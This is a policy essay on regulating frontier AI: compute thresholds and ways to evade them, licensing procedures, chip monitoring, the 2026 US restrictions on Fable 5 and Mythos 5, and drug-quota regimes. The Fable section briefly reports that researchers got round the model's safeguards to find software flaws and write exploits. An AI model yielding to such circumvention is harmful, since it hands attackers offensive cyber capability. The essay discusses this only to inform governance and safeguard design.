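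All of these rates are uncertain. The 2024 study's range is slightly under twofold to about fivefold a year, and the study measured how well models predict text, not what they can do. Estimates based on test scores can mislead because developers can tune a small model to the tests. Some of the fall in required computation also comes from training small models on the answers of large ones. This is arguably not a better algorithm, but a regulator should count it, because a model that learns dangerous abilities from another model is still dangerous. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the required computation 7.2-fold on its own, roughly two years' progress at the threefold rate.

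Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but there are also reasons to raise it. Miotti's treaty would have them meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Heim and Koessler point out that models above a threshold may turn out to pose little risk, and that falling costs bring smaller and smaller developers within its scope. Society may also get better at defending itself. A fixed threshold can therefore end up covering ordinary models that society has adapted to while missing a specialised one that cheaper methods have made dangerous.

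Whether a regulator should raise or lower the review threshold over time depends on what the threshold is for. A regulator worried about one particular ability, such as designing a virus, should lower it as that ability becomes easier to develop. A regulator mainly worried about surprises from the most capable models should raise it as those models advance. A single threshold cannot do both, so a charter meant to address both concerns would need two.

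Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest a way to decide how far to lower the threshold. The regulator would run a broad set of tests on new models and lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less computation than before. For example, if models trained with 10^25 operations scored 60 and a new one scored 60 with 3 × 10^24, the threshold would fall to 3 × 10^24. By then, however, someone would already have trained the new model without review, because it was below the old threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want a substantial safety margin because such tests are still imprecise. A wider margin means reviewing more harmless models.

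MIRI's agreement would instead restrict research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but think the limits would fail without them. At the threefold yearly rate, training that needs 16 H100 chips today would need only one in two and a half years, and a typical home computer could do it a year or two later. Governments would then have to inspect people's homes or give up the limit. The argument is hard to fault if the limit has to last for decades, but it is much weaker for an agency that only reviews models, because the agency can accept that its threshold will miss some.

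### Ways around a compute threshold

A regulator that sets thresholds by training compute has to decide whether to count post-training, the work developers do on a model after its first long training run. Heim and Koessler would count only the first run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and companies fine-tune the same model many times. Yet they also report that improvements made after the first run can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. The 1% figure is also out of date for models that learn to reason step by step. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, and estimates of 4 × 10^24 operations for R1 and 3 × 10^24 for V3 suggest that the extra training added far more than 1%.

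The EU and California count later training towards the total. This is the better rule, although it creates a problem when a different company does the later training. A small firm that spends 10^21 operations adapting someone else's enormous model should not have to ask permission as if it had built the model itself. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested treating a company as the new developer only if it used more than a third of the original training compute. That would exempt the small firm, but also anyone who strips out a model's safeguards, since doing so takes very little computation.

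A model can also do better if it uses more computation when it answers, by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and keeping the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the European, former American and emerging British thresholds all ignore this. Ansari suggests, with illustrative rather than measured figures, that a capability which would normally take 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 if the model used more computation when answering. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) agrees that such scaling threatens the whole approach but describes a limit. Many current techniques stop helping after a point, so if a GPT-4-level model were given 100,000 times more computation in use, most of it could well be wasted.

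Repeated attempts help most when good answers are easy to recognise. Finding software flaws is such a task, because running an exploit shows whether it works. The threshold may therefore be least reliable for one of the dangers governments care about most.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this can produce comparable abilities while keeping total training computation below the threshold. The EU Act's introductory text says that computation used to generate synthetic data should count, but a developer that buys answers from another company's model may have little to declare. The seller is better placed to notice distillation, since it takes a very large number of requests.

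Developers could also divide one training run into several, each below the threshold. Ten successive runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP on the same weights would add up to 9 × 10^22, well into MIRI's band for approval. In principle, the regulator could prevent this by counting all the training that has gone into a set of weights. But it would have to know that the model being trained now is the one that was trained last month, which is difficult if a different company in a different country has taken over the training.

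### Other measures and combinations

Every alternative to compute is better in some respect and worse in another.

| Measure | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, closely | Yes, from chips and time | Efficient or specialised models |
| Measured capabilities | No | Yes, with access to the model | Abilities nobody tested for |
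| Intended use | Yes, if the developer is honest | Hardly | Misuse, and accidents in permitted uses |
| Developer's revenue | Yes | Yes, from accounts | Rich start-ups and armies |
| Number of users | No | Partly | Powerful models that few people use |

Measured capabilities are closest to what a regulator wants to know. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before training. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a test question can significantly alter the result, and that nobody can foresee every ability that might cause harm. Capabilities are therefore a poor basis for deciding who must apply for permission, but a regulator can test a model at intervals during training and use the results to decide what happens next.

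Intended use is the most natural test for ordinary products, since an X-ray reader and a weapons guidance system need different rules. As Baker (2024) explains in *International law and advanced AI*, it is not enough for frontier models, because banning harmful uses addresses deliberate misuse but would not prevent a malfunction or loss of control in a permitted use. The developer of a general-purpose model could also truthfully declare no particular use.

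Heim and Koessler discuss a compromise called effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the methods. A training run of 10^24 operations with methods ten times as efficient as standard ones would count as 10^25. This would correct for drift as methods improve, but only the developer knows how efficient its secret methods are, and it would have an incentive to understate their efficiency.

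Since no measure is good enough alone, most workable schemes combine two, and it matters a great deal whether the charter requires both to be met or only one. California imposes its heaviest duties only on developers that exceed both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. This protects small companies, but a start-up that had raised billions from investors and sold nothing would escape those duties, whatever it was training. The EU presumes risk above 10^25 operations, but the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. This allows it to cover a dangerous model trained with less compute, but leaves developers below the threshold less certain that they are exempt.

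A regulator that both promotes and restricts AI should probably require permission for all models above a compute threshold, and for smaller models only when it can produce specific evidence of danger, such as a test result. Other developers could assume they were free to proceed. A lower threshold for a few narrow fields would also help. The American executive order of 2023 set one for models trained mainly on biological sequences, at 10^23 operations instead of the general 10^26. Specialists could then monitor the small models most likely to help someone make a virus without slowing down work on other small models.

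### Seeing who crosses the line

A threshold is useless if developers can cross it undetected. Baker considers chips the best point of control because governments can count, track and withhold them much more easily than data or algorithms. How closely governments would have to watch depends on where the threshold is set. The figures below assume that H100 chips achieve 40% of their top speed, which is realistic for a large run.

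| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1 month |

Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use, and that intelligence services could probably find those with around 10,000. If so, a regulator could enforce a threshold of 10^26 FLOP largely by monitoring large data centres, since anyone using a site too small to find would need most of a year or longer to cross it. If the threshold were 10^24 FLOP, a hidden site with a few thousand chips could cross it in a week or two. Lowering the threshold to keep up with drift therefore makes enforcement harder.

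MIRI's solution is to require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. According to the *Summary*, that is about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. The university could still use its chips remotely, and it would not need permission for training below the 10^22 threshold. But it would have to let inspectors into the building, so it would face some oversight even below the threshold.

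Governments would use sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with the technicians who build data centres to find the smaller clusters. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry of chips, records of each change of owner, and identity checks on buyers. These measures would help even if some chips went missing. If the registry showed that at most 1,000 H100s were unaccounted for, the table would give a limit on what anyone could secretly train with them in a month.

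Gomes's smuggling case suggests that the real number could be higher. At MIRI's price of about $31,000 per chip, the smuggling network's $160 million would have bought about 5,000 H100s. A single buyer with all of them could have passed 10^24 FLOP in about six days, but would have needed more than a year and a half to pass 10^26. Smuggling on this scale would therefore undermine a low threshold far more than a high one.

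More fundamentally, chip tracking shows where chips are but not what they are doing. A data centre serving a chatbot to millions of people can contain the same machines as one training a new model. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to examine what the machines are running, which Scher and colleagues think currently requires physical access. They expect chips that could reliably report their own use, even to a hostile government, to take another two to five years to develop. Even those chips might reveal only that a model was being trained, not whether it would diagnose cancer or attack a power grid.

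Companies that rent out computing power could fill part of the gap, since they know who their customers are and how much each one uses. Scholefield and colleagues would require them to report this to a designated authority. One of the better arguments for collecting these reports internationally is that a developer could rent from three companies in three countries and stay below the review threshold with each. The reports would therefore be of little use unless one body received them all.

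Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor or control models in use and found that fifteen already had some commercial technology behind them. None was adequate against a capable state running the model itself. A regulator that misses a training run may therefore be unable to stop the model from being used.

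## Licensing: how a request is reviewed and decided

Once a project crosses a review threshold, an agency has to decide what evidence to ask for, then decide whether to approve the project before it loses its value. A draft treaty on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, describes this stage clause by clause. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency to review training runs.

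*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, mainly aims to stop anyone from building AI that could destroy humanity, though its preamble also seeks to preserve access to AI's benefits. The drafters admit that they are not policymakers or experts in international law and that many of their numbers are guesses, but the text is specific enough to show where a licensing procedure could go wrong.

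### One request under the draft treaty

Suppose a Brazilian company wants to train a model to read chest X-rays, using 5 × 10^22 operations. The training would take sixteen H100 chips about five weeks. Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It* requires the agency to review every run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations.

The company can't apply by itself. Brazil's government has to report the run before it starts, submit all the training code and an estimate of the compute, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The agency may refuse the run if that access is inadequate. These duties help restrict AI, because the code and data help show whether the model really is for X-rays. Filing through a government also makes a state answerable for each run. But a government could withhold the application of a company that had offended it, and Article IV gives the company no other way to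 apply.

The agency's staff would also see the trade secrets of every company that applied. They would have to log their access and protect the data against copying, and the agency could share what it learned only if it found a violation. Those rules would not stop an inspector from remembering a training method and taking it to a competitor or an intelligence service.

Engineers often adjust a training run when it goes badly, so the agency approves a set of small changes in advance and the developer only has to report the ones it makes. This helps development because the X-ray company, for example, would not have to stop and apply again. A dishonest developer could split one large change into many small ones, so the agency would need to limit their combined effect.

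If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the request is approved. This also helps promote AI, because an understaffed or hostile agency cannot block a project by ignoring it. However, the agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time. Governments may appeal against "excessive delays" to the agency's director or its Executive Council, but the text does not define "excessive". An official who wanted to stop the X-ray project without refusing it could send Brazil a notice every month.

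If extensions were abolished, developers could flood the agency with complicated applications and hope that some went through by default. A better rule would limit the number of extensions and require a written reason for each. Even the basic 30 days is long for small projects, since a run of 10^22 operations takes those sixteen chips only about a week.

Article IV also has no standard for deciding whether a fully documented run is safe enough, and it doesn't require the agency to consider the model's benefits. Without a proportionality test, the agency could refuse the X-ray model for almost any reason.

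Once training begins, the agency may monitor it and ask for the finished model and for checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Under Article XIII of *If Anyone Builds It*, agency officials may test models from declared runs at the agency's own facilities or in monitored data centres, and use the results to revise the thresholds. Monitoring helps the agency restrict AI by revealing danger early, and helps it promote AI by allowing it to approve runs that it would refuse if it couldn't check them again. But a checkpoint can be as valuable to a thief as the finished model, so a central store of them would be an obvious target. It would be safer to test each model where the developer trained it.

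If the agency finds "worrisome" capabilities or behaviours, it may pause the run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe to continue. Pausing a whole class makes sense if many developers use the same dangerous method, but this power would also let the agency stop every medical model in the world because one of them looked alarming. Article IV includes an appeal against slow reviews but none against a pause.

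The Executive Council can vote by a two-thirds majority to create carve-outs for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, in forms the Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can create a presumption of approval for runs like the Brazilian one, or allow supervised runs above the treaty's 10^24 ceiling.

The treaty allows larger projects mainly through carve-outs, which developers could abuse by choosing a convenient label. A label such as "medical" describes a model's purpose but doesn't limit what it can do. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes how researchers reversed the goal of a drug-design program so that it looked for toxic molecules. In under six hours, the program proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. A safer carve-out would specify the training data and the kind of output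 as well as the purpose.

The voting rules make it easier to restrict AI than to enable it. The council has 15 members, so an exemption would need ten votes if all of them took part. In an emergency, the Director-General can act alone to change the compute limits for 30 days, after which a simple majority of those voting can keep the change. These rules suit drafters who fear extinction, but in an agency with a dual mandate, six members could block even a popular medical exemption.

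The agreement that MIRI published in November 2025 has the same numerical limits but different institutions. Runs in the review band need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Requiring both would reassure each country that the other did not control the process, but it would also let either one veto a Brazilian X-ray model.

### How a test can turn a refusal into an approval

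An agency with a standard for approval could make these decisions less arbitrary. Let p be the chance that a system is harmful, B the benefit if it is safe, and H the harm if it is not. Approval is worth more than refusal only if (1 − p)B is greater than pH, which means

p < B / (B + H)

In a hypothetical case where B = 1 and H = 50, the limit is 1/51, or about 1.96%. A request with p = 2% narrowly fails, because approving it is worth −0.02 on average and refusing it is worth 0.

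Now suppose the agency has a test that catches 80% of harmful systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If it received 10,000 requests like this one, it would expect the following results.

| | Test finds nothing | Test raises an alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems | 8,820 | 980 | 9,800 |
| Harmful systems | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Chance of harm | 0.45% | 14% | 2% |

A clear result brings the chance of harm well below the limit, so the agency should approve the 8,860 systems that receive one and refuse the rest. The approved systems produce 8,820 units of benefit and 40 × 50 = 2,000 units of harm. The net benefit is 6,820 units, or about 0.68 per request, compared with 0 for refusing everything. Although the review is a restriction, it lets a careful agency approve thousands of safe projects that it would otherwise have to refuse.

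Most of the refusals would still be mistakes in hindsight. Of the 1,140 systems that set off an alarm, 980 are safe, or about 86%. But refusing them is right on the evidence available at the time, because a 14% chance of harm is seven times the limit. Critics could accurately cite many good projects that the agency had blocked.

Those developers would ask for another test. If the agency repeated a test of the same accuracy, and its errors were independent of the earlier ones, 882 of the safe systems and 32 of the harmful ones would pass. A system that passed would have a 3.5% chance of being harmful, which is still too high. The agency should therefore ask for a more accurate test or a safer model rather than let developers retake a test until they pass.

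Testing is also wasteful for very safe projects. With these numbers, it is better than immediate approval only when p is above about 0.25%, because below that the losses from false alarms exceed the losses the test prevents. When p is above about 8.3%, the agency should refuse even if the test finds no problem, because the remaining risk is still too high. A review threshold should keep projects below 0.25% out of the queue.

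Delay also reduces the policy's value. If waiting destroys a fraction d of the benefit, the policy is worth 0.882(1 − d) − 0.2, which falls to zero when d is about 77%. For a model that would be obsolete after a year, with its benefit spread evenly over that year, this happens after a wait of just over nine months. A longer review would be no better than a refusal, and it would also leave the developer uncertain for months.

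The calculation assumes that the agency knows how accurate its test is. The accuracy need not be exactly 80% for the conclusion to hold, since a test that caught only 40% of harmful systems would still be worth about 0.28 per request. The conclusion is much more sensitive to the size of the harm, H. If H were above about 220, a clear result would no longer justify approval, so a test this crude is useless against the catastrophes that most worry the treaty's drafters.

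Measuring the tests' accuracy would be difficult because the agency would need examples of models known to be harmful. Researchers could train small models with hidden dangerous abilities and count how many the testers found, but real dangers might look different. The X-ray company has only code and a plan when it files, so the arithmetic applies best to deciding whether to release a model or continue training it from a checkpoint.

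### Deadlines and drug safety

Deadlines limit the harm from delay, but they may lead officials to test less carefully. The best evidence comes from medicines. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies in return for quicker decisions. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs.

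In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted market withdrawals and "black box" warnings, the strongest a drug's label can carry.

The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the figures. An FDA official, Douglas Throckmorton, added that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, the drugs in the comparison group might be unusual.

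Carpenter published a correction in July. He admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new rates as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. The difference shrank from nearly fivefold to threefold. It was based on only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a handful of mistakes could change it noticeably.

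Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with richer FDA data and found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that those approvals again had more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, objected that this work left out obvious alternative explanations and contained clear data errors. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so each side was defending its earlier position.

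A drug may reach its deadline because it is hard to assess, and haste would then not explain its later problems. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) partly avoids this difficulty by looking at dates that have little to do with any particular drug. Approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Drugs approved at those times had significantly more harmful effects, including deaths, and the pattern was strongest for the most rushed drugs. These results make it more likely that haste causes some of the harm, although regulators may still choose which drugs to finish reviewing before a holiday.

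An AI agency would have more reason to hurry than the FDA if requests it did not answer in time were approved automatically. With the invented numbers above, if a rushed test caught only 50% of harmful systems, the value of each review would fall from 0.68 to 0.38. A delay that destroyed a third of the benefit would cause about the same loss. Extra time is therefore worth taking if it restores the test's accuracy and destroys less than about a third of the benefit.

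A target like the FDA's 90% leaves room for difficult cases to run late. The 2021 study also suggests spreading approvals more evenly, or placing some drugs from busy periods in a "holding tank" for another review before final approval, according to the Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*. An AI agency could similarly issue provisional licences, though not for open-weight releases.

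### The American restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The closest thing to AI licensing in 2026 began on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards because Anthropic built it for general use. Commerce demanded an "individually-validated license" and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

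This directive led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone. It also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, the order came after Amazon researchers got round Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and write exploits. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which the method found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too. If Anthropic was right, the order prevented very little harm. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the risk, and the government published no evidence that could be used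 to check its account.

Commerce restored access in stages. On 26 June it dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of trusted partners. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Commerce lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce kept the right to reconsider if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to the Reuters story summarised in Infostart's *Már bárki hozzáférhet a veszélyesnek ítélt mesterséges intelligenciákhoz is* (2026). Those promises included looking for security risks and reporting malicious use. Anthropic also agreed to let the government test future frontier models before release.

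To repair the flaw, Anthropic added a classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for dangerous requests. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how many unknown ones would succeed. Outsiders also can't tell whether the trade-off was worthwhile without knowing the rate of false alarms.

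The American procedure was faster than the draft treaty's, but it had few safeguards against error. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026). Members of the House had already written to Commerce to ask for its legal basis (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

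The legal basis was weak in several places. Commerce restricted foreigners from every country, relying partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia. It also treated answering a question over the internet as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this "a considerable stretch", since the user never sees the weights or the code. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had issued three opinions since 2009 that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to bring remote access under the export rules. Commerce could reply that access makes distillation possible. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June.

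Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set by statute (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The process that followed was still informal. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July two people told CNBC that the administration was choosing which organisations could use new frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approved releases, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

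By October the administration had a framework for reviewing new models but had not published it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework is officially voluntary, but a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best product for 18 days may not feel free to decline a review. It also cannot appeal the outcome, because the government says it does not make a decision.

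Other countries would not trust an international agency until it published its rules. A foreign ministry that lost access to Mythos 5 in June had no criteria to meet and no application to submit to regain it. The trusted partners who got the model back first were all American.

### Registration, notice, audit and liability

A regulator can also supervise developers without making them wait for permission.

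| Tool | What the developer does | When the regulator can act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Identifies itself | After it breaks a rule | Gives little information about any one model |
| Prior notice | Describes a project before starting | Before the start, if it may object | A busy regulator may miss a bad project |
| Audit | Lets outsiders check its controls | After the auditor reports | Good paperwork can hide a dangerous model |
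| Liability | Pays for the harm it causes | After the harm | The harm may exceed what it can pay |
| Licence | Waits for permission | Before the start | Delay and wrong refusals |

New York requires its largest developers to register through a state portal by 1 January 2027 and, from then on, to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is small for a company with over $500 million in revenue. Registration puts little burden on developers and gives the authorities a contact, but it would not have stopped anyone from releasing Fable 5.

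Under the draft treaty, a run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, so an uncontroversial application is in effect prior notice with a waiting period. The procedure becomes a true licence only when the agency asks for more time or refuses. This compromise is sensible for projects that are probably safe, but less so for those near the ceiling, where the agency's failure to read an application could allow something irreversible.

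Audits are spreading faster than licences. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Tam, *United States*). The companies that signed the White House's voluntary accord agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a first meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. An auditor can check whether a developer kept its promises to test a model and guard the weights. Someone else still has to decide whether those promises were good enough, and an auditor hired by the developer may be reluctant to raise the question.

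Under liability, a regulator does not have to predict anything. In the earlier example, a company that had to pay for all 50 units of harm would expect to pay 0.02 × 50 = 1, slightly more than its expected benefit of 0.98, so it would not go ahead. This is the same decision the agency would make, but the company might have better information. If the company would go bankrupt after paying 10 units, however, its expected cost would be only 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, and it would proceed. Liability therefore works best for harms that developers or their insurers can afford to pay for, which do not include the catastrophes that lead people to propose licences.

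Courts would also have to establish who was responsible. *How to Count AIs*, an article on the legal identity of AI systems, observes that systems can copy, split and merge, which makes it hard to know which one caused an injury. It proposes tying every action by an AI to a human principal. That would help if a known company's system committed fraud, but someone who used stolen weights would be unlikely to identify themselves.

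Registration, audits, liability and licensing work better together than as alternatives. Registration and audits suit developers whose projects are unlikely to do much harm, and liability gives those developers a reason to be careful when officials aren't checking. Requiring a licence is justified when the harm would be too large to compensate or impossible to reverse, and the agency has a test good enough to change its decision.

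### Whether licences protect large companies

Critics of licensing often suspect that established companies want it in order to keep competitors out. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that an industry with enough political power will try to use the state to control entry. In AI the suspicion dates at least from May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI again called for tighter rules on 30 November 2026, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026).

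An application costs a small developer about as much as a large one. Suppose each application takes $200,000 of lawyers' and engineers' time. That is 0.1% of the cost of a $200 million training run. At the bottom of the draft treaty's review band, a developer could train a model by renting 16 chips for a week at $3 an hour each, or about $8,000 in total. The application would cost 25 times as much as the training, and most small laboratories would give up.

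Defenders of licensing can therefore answer the charge much more easily if the threshold is high. Only well-funded companies can train frontier models, and they can also afford the paperwork. The biggest developers would also be the ones waiting for permission. The American restrictions in 2026 affected Anthropic and OpenAI, while smaller companies continued as before.

Both companies have also pointed to their own decisions to pause tests and releases that did not meet their safety standards. Those pauses cost them money, which is some evidence of sincerity. But this does not refute the charge, because executives can sincerely believe in a rule that also hurts their competitors.

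Revenue exemptions like New York's spare small firms, but they also exempt start-ups that have plenty of funding and little revenue. An agency with a duty to promote safe AI could instead pay for small applicants' tests and lend them secure facilities. The X-ray company would still have to pass the tests, but it would not need a legal department to apply. Staff who helped with an application should have no part in deciding it.

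Selective access may entrench customers as well as developers. A bank on the list of trusted partners could use Mythos 5 to find and repair its software flaws while its competitors waited. The wait in June was short, but a slower agency could extend it to months, and banks would lobby hard to be on the list. The agency could reduce that advantage by publishing the criteria, letting any organisation apply, and setting a date by which access would widen unless new evidence justified keeping it restricted.

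## Limiting use to what is needed: quotas and exemptions

A licensing agency decides whether a project is safe enough to go ahead. A regulator can also ask whether anyone needs the project, and refuse even a fairly safe one if nobody does. Two international regimes have worked this way for decades. International drug control limits each country to a yearly quota. The treaty that protects the ozone layer banned most uses of certain chemicals, with exceptions for uses that society could not yet do without. Both regimes also had to keep medicines available to patients.

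### How drug control measures need

Governments began to tie the drug trade to need in the 1920s. According to a United Nations legal history, *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*, a 1925 treaty allowed exports only if the importing country certified that it needed the drugs for medical and scientific purposes. The main treaty today is the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961*. Its preamble calls the medical use of these drugs "indispensable for the relief of pain and suffering" and addiction a "serious evil".

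Article 9 requires the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) to "endeavour" both to limit drugs to the adequate amount that medicine and science require and to ensure their availability for those purposes. Because the same verb applies to both duties, neither has priority. Three of the Board's thirteen members must have medical or pharmaceutical experience and come from a World Health Organization list. No member may hold a position that would compromise their impartiality.

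The United Nations convention sets out a yearly cycle:

1. Each government estimates how much of each drug its patients and researchers will use, how much its factories will turn into other drugs, and how large a stock it will hold. It also explains its method.
2. The Board examines the estimates and confirms them as quickly as possible. It can amend a figure only if the government agrees, but in a dispute it may publish its own. If a country files nothing, the Board makes the estimate.
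3. A government that expects to run short can file a supplementary estimate during the year, with an explanation.
4. Governments report what they made, used and traded, and the Board compares the results with the estimates.

For each drug, the limit for the year is

manufacture + imports ≤ medical and scientific use + use in making other drugs + exports + additions to stocks

where use and stocks count only up to the estimates. Suppose a country estimates that its patients will need 100 kg of morphine and its stocks another 10 kg, uses exactly those amounts, and exports nothing. Its limit is 110 kg. If it makes and imports 125 kg, the Board deducts any of the extra 15 kg that remains at the end of the year from the next year's limit. If other countries have exported more to it than its estimates allow, the Board can notify them. They must then stop for the rest of the year, unless the country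 files a supplementary estimate or a shipment is essential for treating the sick.

Governments kept one large exemption for themselves. They may hold "special stocks" for government purposes, and the Board may not question the amounts. States would probably want the same exemption for military AI, and a regulator that granted this exemption could not know how much dangerous capability its members held.

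### Unequal access to morphine

Patients in most of the world still get very little morphine. INCB (2026) reports that consumption remains heavily concentrated in the developed countries of North America and Europe. IDPC's *INCB recommends increased morphine production for palliative care* (2025) reports that 33,547 kg a year is used directly for palliative care, only 4,750 kg of it in low- and middle-income countries. INCB estimates that the world needs at least 43,000 kg for every region to reach a minimally adequate level. The shortfall of about 9,450 kg is less than 5% of the 211,202 kg that manufacturers turned into codeine and other substances, so the world could make enough.

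The Board's minimum is 200 standard daily doses of opioids per million people per day. IDPC gives figures of 27,709 for the United States and 92 for Namibia.

The gap in medical opioid supply between rich and poorer countries is narrowing. According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Opioids for Medical Use*, supply per person rose by 263% in low- and middle-income countries between 2015 and 2024 and fell by 15% in rich ones. Poorer countries still had less than 6% as much per person as rich countries in 2024, though these figures imply that they had less than 1.5% in 2015.

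Observers disagree about how much drug control contributes to the shortage. The Global Commission on Drug Policy, a group that includes former heads of state, argued in 2015 that governments had put preventing abuse far ahead of relieving pain. Some countries require special prescription forms, limit a prescription to a few days' supply, or threaten doctors with prosecution for mistakes. Doctors there may decide that prescribing morphine is not worth the risk.

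The INCB puts more emphasis on poor forecasting, and in its 2023 annual report it attributes the disparities partly to countries that misjudge their medical requirements. According to a United Nations press release, the overall supply meets the requirements that governments report, though many countries still have difficulty buying morphine. But a country whose hospitals have rarely had morphine may report that it needs very little, which would make the supply look sufficient even if many of its patients were in pain.

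The quota is probably a minor cause of poor access to morphine, because a government can raise its estimate during the year and the Board cannot change that estimate without the government's consent. National rules, prices and a lack of trained staff seem to matter much more. Uganda, for example, widened access from 2004 by letting specially trained nurses prescribe morphine, without leaving the treaty.

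The treaty deserves criticism for enforcing the Board's two duties unevenly. The Board can deduct an excess from a country's limit and have exporters stop their shipments. It has no comparable power when a country's patients get too little, though it can publish the figures, train officials, and ask manufacturing countries to produce more, as the INCB has done. Officials who worry about the Board's reaction therefore have more reason to fear a wrong approval than a wrong refusal. An AI charter could produce the same bias if it gave a regulator two equal duties but attached sanctions to only one.

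The quota did not prevent excess either. Although the United States belonged to the treaty, its doctors prescribed opioids far too freely from the 1990s, with disastrous results. A quota based on a country's own claims does little to restrain a country that overstates its needs. It also does little about illegal production. Synthetic drugs are potent, fairly easy to make and easy to hide, and many of their ingredients have lawful uses, which INCB says has helped criminal groups get round the controls.

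### Essential uses of ozone-depleting chemicals

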